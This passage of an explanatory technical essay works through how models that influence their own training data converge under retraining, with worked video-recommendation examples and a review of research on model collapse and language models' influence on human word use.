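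Let f*(x) be this *stable signal* for an item with features x, and let fₜ(x) be the prediction of the model in use. After deployment, the average outcome is

αf*(x) + βfₜ(x)

where α is the weight of the signal, greater than zero, and β is the weight of the model's own prediction. When the platform retrains, it minimises the squared error plus a penalty of δ times the squared prediction. If m is the average outcome for an item, the best prediction a makes (a − m)² + δa² as small as possible. The slope of this expression is zero at a = m/(1 + δ), so each round gives

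fₜ₊₁ = (αf* + βfₜ) / (1 + δ)

The stable point is αf*/(1 + δ − β), and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by β/(1 + δ). Retraining therefore converges if |β| < 1 + δ, which the platform can always ensure by making the penalty δ large enough. If it sets δ to 2β, as Hardt suggests for reinforcing feedback, the factor is below one half however strong the influence is.

Every round adds the same multiple of f*, while the starting model's contribution shrinks. The predictions therefore end up in the right proportion to one another, which Hardt calls recovering the *direction* of the signal. Their overall size depends on α, β and δ, so it can be far too large or too small. Cyffers and colleagues use the same formula for a single weight and choose the penalty to restore the original size.

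Hardt's result also holds when the model changes how often each kind of item or person appears in the data, provided that no kind disappears, because the platform finds the best prediction for each kind separately. These changes would matter if the model were too simple to fit every kind, or if the platform had too few records of some kinds. A similar result holds for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a borrower defaults, if the model's score shifts the log-odds of the outcome in proportion to the score.

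### A signal with a tenth of the weight

Suppose that α is 0.1 and β is 0.9, and that a good video's quality is worth 10 minutes of watch time above the average. The first model wrongly predicts 10 minutes below the average for this video. A bad video has the opposite values, so the model ranks the two correctly once it predicts above-average watch time for the good one.

| Round | Prediction, no penalty | Prediction, penalty 1.8 |
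|---|---|---|
| Start | −10 | −10 |
| 1 | −8 | −2.86 |
| 2 | −6.2 | −0.56 |
| 3 | −4.58 | 0.18 |
| 7 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Stable point | 10 | 0.53 |

Without a penalty, each round leaves 90 per cent of the error it started with, so a tenfold reduction takes 22 rounds. A platform that completes a round every night would need about three weeks, but a lender whose rounds last eighteen months would need 33 years. With a penalty of 1.8, each round leaves 32 per cent of the distance to the stable point, so three rounds reduce that distance about thirtyfold.

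The thirtyfold reduction overstates the improvement, because the stable point is also 19 times smaller. After three rounds, the remaining distance is two thirds of the stable point's value. But the ranking is right after three rounds instead of seven. A platform that knows β can also undo the shrinkage by multiplying the predictions by (1 + δ − β)/(1 − β), which is 19 here.

The penalty speeds up retraining because smaller predictions have less influence on what people watch. This may not hold on a real platform. If the platform always puts the video with the highest prediction at the top of the page, shrinking all predictions by the same factor doesn't change the page, so the model's influence is as strong as before.

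### When only the ranking matters

For such a platform, Hardt proposes *normalisation*. After each retraining, the platform rescales all predictions by a common factor so that their overall size is always one, and then deploys them. If φₜ is the angle between the predictions and the signal, then for any β of at least zero

tan(φₜ/2) ≤ (β/(α + β))ᵗ · tan(φ₀/2)

An angle of zero means all predictions are in the right proportion. The platform does not have to choose a penalty, and the predictions cannot grow without limit, but the method is slow when the signal is weak. If the first model is unrelated to quality, the angle starts at 90 degrees. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.9, it is still 71 degrees after three rounds, and it is guaranteed to be below 10 degrees only after 24 rounds.

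Predictions eventually improve from every starting point except the exact opposite of the signal, which is where the two-video example happens to start. There, retraining shrinks the wrong predictions, but rescaling makes them as large as before.

Both methods preserve the ranking only if feedback is equally strong for all items. Suppose the signal contributes 1 minute for a lecture and 0.8 for a short clip, but placement affects the clip more, with β = 0.7 for the clip and 0.5 for the lecture. Without a penalty, the predictions settle at 2 for the lecture and 2.67 for the clip, which wrongly ranks the clip higher. A penalty of 1 gives 0.67 and 0.62 and restores the right order, because it reduces the effect of the difference in feedback.

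### Estimating the feedback from two retrainings

An organisation with few rounds may not need to wait for convergence. In Hardt's model, each change in the predictions is β/(1 + δ) times the previous change. Two consecutive retrainings therefore reveal β:

β = (1 + δ) · (fₜ₊₂ − fₜ₊₁) / (fₜ₊₁ − fₜ)

With many items, the platform fits one line through the origin to all the pairs of changes and uses the line's slope as the ratio. It can then calculate the signal's contribution, αf* = (1 + δ)fₜ₊₁ − βfₜ, and the stable point of plain retraining, αf*/(1 − β).

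In the example without a penalty, the first three predictions are −10, −8 and −6.2. The changes are 2 and 1.8, so β is 0.9, the signal contributes −8 + 9 = 1 minute, and the stable point is 10. The platform has deployed only the models that predict −10 and −8, and it can now deploy the stable model directly. Deploying the −6.2 model and retraining as usual would raise the prediction only to −4.58.

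This suits a lender or hospital better than most methods, because it requires no deliberately bad models. It also works best in the early rounds, when the predictions still change a lot. However, the stable point is not always worth reaching. If β is 2 in the example, the stable prediction for the good video is −1, which reverses the ranking. A platform that cares about quality should then rank by αf*.

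The formula assumes unlimited data, and sampling noise can make its result badly wrong. If each retrained prediction is typically off by 0.1 minutes, the estimate of β from this one video is typically off by 0.07. With a true β of 0.9, an error of that size could put the estimate at 0.83, which gives a stable point of 1.8 minutes, or at 0.97, which gives 57 minutes. Using many videos averages out most of the noise, but the error in the first retrained model affects both changes and biases the estimate downwards. If these errors are as large as the true changes, the estimate will be about 0.4 instead of 0.9, however many videos the platform uses.

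Changes in the signal over time can be just as damaging. Suppose the signal's contribution rises from 1 to 1.4 minutes between the two retrainings because viewers have become more interested in the topic. The second retraining then returns −5.8 instead of −6.2, and the estimate of β is 1.1. The platform would calculate a stable point of −30, although the true one is now 14. Hardt shows that penalised retraining itself is much less affected, since the effect of its starting point still fades and its results follow a signal that eventually settles.

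The single ratio also fails when the prediction for one item affects another. Suppose two videos compete for attention, and each minute of predicted watch time adds 0.6 minutes to a video's own watch time and takes 0.3 from the other's. If the signal contributes 1 minute for one video and 0.5 for the other, plain retraining settles at predictions of 3.6 and −1.4 minutes. Competition turns a moderate difference in quality into predictions on opposite sides of the average, so even the direction of the signal is lost. The organisation would have to estimate the whole feedback matrix, which takes at least one deployment per feature.

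### Language models trained on model-written text

Hardt applies the same idea to the mixture introduced earlier, in which the current model wrote a share λ of the training text and the rest comes from a stable source, P*. Here P* is the stable signal. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, training reproduces the mixture exactly, so

Pₜ − P* = λᵗ · (P₀ − P*)

The initial error shrinks geometrically at any fixed λ below one. It still shrinks to zero if the fresh share declines towards zero, provided that the share's sum over all rounds is infinite.

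This formula assumes that the developer discards each training set after use. If the developer instead keeps all the sets and adds a batch of constant size in each round, the error after t rounds falls only as t to the power −r, where r is the share of fresh text in each batch. After a hundred rounds, a new batch is only about one per cent of the pool, so it does little to offset the old text.

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) give some idea of realistic shares in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million web pages from 2019 to 2026, ran AI detectors on them and corrected for the detectors' errors. In August 2026, about 24 per cent of pages contained text that a language model had written or edited, and since early 2025 the share has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year. The last row of the table uses the remaining 76 per cent as the fresh share. The other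 figures are illustrative, and the initial pool is as large as each later batch.

| Fresh share | Error left after 3 rounds, old data discarded | Error left after 3 rounds, old data kept | Rounds for a tenfold reduction, discarded | Rounds for a tenfold reduction, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 90% | 22 | about 15 billion |
| 50% | 13% | 55% | 4 | 127 |
| 76% | 1.4% | 37% | 2 | 23 |

The web figure is only a rough guide to λ. It counts pages instead of words, and it includes pages that a person wrote and a model only edited. It also covers both old and new pages in a snapshot, so the share among new pages is probably higher. But developers can favour better sources. Visokay and colleagues find AI text on 11.6 per cent of pages from the most central websites and 27.5 per cent of pages from the least connected.

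Keeping old data slows the correction of a bad start, but it also protects a good one. In this theory, if the initial pool contains only text from P*, neither the first model nor any later one has any error, whatever the share of synthetic text. Even a model trained only on its own output does not change. This contradicts the best-known experiments on the subject because Hardt assumes unlimited data.

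### Collapse and accumulation

Rare text can disappear from a finite dataset by chance. A phrase that should appear once on average has a 37 per cent chance of not appearing at all, and a model that learns only from that dataset cannot recover it. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) identified such sampling errors as the main cause of *model collapse*, in which a model first loses rare cases and may eventually produce output that barely varies.

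Researchers fine-tuned a language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, used it to generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. Without any original data, perplexity on real articles rose from 20 to 28. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better. When they kept a random 10 per cent of the original data in each generation, performance declined only slightly.

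The decline may have had a cause besides finite samples. Shumailov and colleagues generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuations instead of sampling from everything the model might write. Each training set was therefore narrower than the model's own distribution, which would reduce variety even with unlimited data.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers rarely throw away their original data. They trained small language models (9 to 125 million parameters) from scratch on simple children's stories. When each model's output replaced the previous training set, the loss on real stories rose from one generation to the next. When they added the output to everything collected so far, the loss stayed the same or fell. The larger training set did not fully explain this, because the loss still rose,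 though more slowly, with purely synthetic sets of the same growing size.

Their analysis of linear regression shows why. If synthetic data replace the old data, every generation adds a sampling error of the same size, so after 100 generations the total is about 100 times the first error. If the data accumulate, the error added by generation i is only about 1/i² as large as the first, so the total never exceeds about 1.64 times the first error.

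Even with accumulation, the error rose slowly in an experiment with generated faces, and the model stopped producing details such as glasses. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers, which explains how researchers could look at the same graph and disagree about whether a model had collapsed. They consider the most catastrophic predictions unrealistic but take the disappearance of rare cases seriously. A model's average loss can stay stable while the model gets worse for people with unusual dialects or needs.

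Wang, Niu and Li (2026) extend the mixture theory to finite samples in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*. They prove that a model trained on an accumulating pool of data still converges to the true distribution. The error falls as t^(−p), where p is the real-data share, unless the model would learn more slowly than that even from clean data. Hardt's theory has the same exponent.

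They also fine-tuned a language model about the same size as Shumailov and colleagues' for 50 rounds. With no real text, its output lost almost all its variety and its predictions of real articles got steadily worse. With 10 per cent real text in each round, its output stayed varied and its predictions kept improving. This supports the claim that a small share of real text is enough to prevent collapse. The experiment doesn't test the rate, because the true distribution of the articles is unknown and the researchers kept training the same model on each new batch instead of retraining it on the whole pool.

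*Context Collapse*, a review from 2026, reports a less reassuring result, a proof that as little as 0.1 per cent synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. This is compatible with Hardt's result because the proof concerns a single training run with synthetic data from a fixed, flawed source, while the source in Hardt's loop improves from round to round. But a developer training one model has to use today's text, with its flaws.

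The kind of synthetic text also matters, which a single share λ cannot capture. In large-scale tests of a single training run, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that adding generated textbooks increased the loss on other kinds of text, especially with small datasets. Other types of synthetic data helped substantially when mixed in the right proportion.

Developers also train their models on one another's output. According to *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), a model in such a network can learn entirely from synthetic text without collapsing if all its sources trace back to stable data. It collapses if errors reach it from a model without that link to stable data. One developer's careless practices can therefore harm another's model, even if the second developer is careful.

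An average over many possible runs can hide these problems. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) points out that a developer carries out only one sequence of training runs, and describes an experiment in which the final model's output loses all variety with probability one. Hardt's formulas leave out sampling error, so they cannot predict this loss.

### Is there a fixed signal to recover?

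All the positive results so far depend on a source that the model does not change. The best evidence for such a source comes from music. In the MusicLab experiment, described in *The Benefits of Social Influence in Optimized Cultural Markets*, people chose among unknown songs, and some could see how popular each song was with others. This information distorted the link between popularity and quality. But *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) reanalysed the choices of 14,000 participants and found that social influence affected which songs they sampled, but had no material effect on whether they downloaded a song once they had listened to it.

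A platform could predict the share of listeners who download a song instead of its total downloads, because the share depends less on where the platform places the song. However, the participants chose among unfamiliar songs in a single experiment, which does not show whether years of recommendations would change what they enjoy. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) warns that repeated choices may reflect earlier exposure as much as an independent preference.

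*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) compared web text from different years in three large training collections and found that its vocabulary, grammar and topics shift over time, partly because the crawler visits different websites. Slow drift in P* does not ruin retraining, but Lee and Zrnic, who study this case, assume that the drift is independent of the model.

That assumption is doubtful for language. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, analysed unscripted conversation in more than 800,000 podcast episodes. ChatGPT used the word "delve" unusually often. Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" appeared in 44 per cent more science and technology episodes than expected from the earlier trends of comparable words.

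They also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture game with a chatbot that used a particular synonym, such as "mug" for "cup". When the participants later described new pictures without the chatbot, they used its word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent. Participants were randomly assigned the word they saw, so the chatbot must have caused the difference. The test came only three minutes after the game, so it does not show how long the effect lasts.

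In the podcast data, people also seem to have reacted against a model. Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and then fell to 15 per cent below the expected level, as the word became known as a sign of AI text and a newer model became freely available. Other words, such as "meticulous" and "showcase", stayed more common. In Hardt's terms, β differed between words and may have changed sign for "delve", which would invalidate an estimate based on two retrainings.

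Other evidence suggests caution about the size of the effect. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) also found that AI-associated words were becoming more common in unscripted speech, but that models may only have accelerated changes already under way. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) found that, in AI research abstracts from 2020 and 2025, changes in topic outweighed any measurable drift of human style towards that of language models. The analysis excluded abstracts that a detector did not confidently classify as human, so it may have missed the writers whose style had changed most.

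Separating human text from synthetic text is also becoming harder. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) finds that when people ask models to edit texts, the models change the meaning in ways that human editors do not. An essay edited by a model belongs neither to P* nor to the model's own distribution. Wang, Niu and Li leave such mixed text as an open problem. They also prove that if the supposedly real data come from a fixed but biased source, retraining converges to that source, including its biases.

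Suppose that the signal in the video example also follows the model, with viewers' taste moving 5 per cent of the way towards the platform's current prediction in each round. Taste starts at 10 and the prediction at −10, with α = 0.1, β = 0.9 and no penalty as before. Retraining still converges, but taste and the prediction both settle at 3.3 instead of 10. If taste moves 20 per cent of the way in each round, both settle at −3.3, so viewers end up disliking a video they originally liked. The final model predicts watch time perfectly in both cases, so the platform cannot tell from its latest data that the result depends on the mistake in its first model.

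*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar loop for generated text and images. Users choose their favourite among several outputs, the developer trains the next model on the chosen ones, and users' preferences drift towards what the new model produces. If the developer uses no other data, an output with a large enough head start eventually crowds out all the others and users come to prefer it, so which output wins depends on the starting point.

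Adding enough data from a fixed reference source leads instead to a single outcome, whatever the starting point. But if users choose an output that matches their taste perfectly over its exact opposite 88 per cent of the time, the bounds that Wei and colleagues prove guarantee convergence only when more than 99 per cent of the training data come from the reference source. These bounds allow for the worst case, so much less reference data may be enough in practice.

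The reference data also help determine where users' preferences end up. Wei and colleagues propose using this to steer the system, with an algorithm that selects reference data to preserve a chosen level of diversity at the lowest cost. A developer who does this is partly deciding what people will come to like, and can no longer claim that retraining simply finds tastes users have independently of the model.
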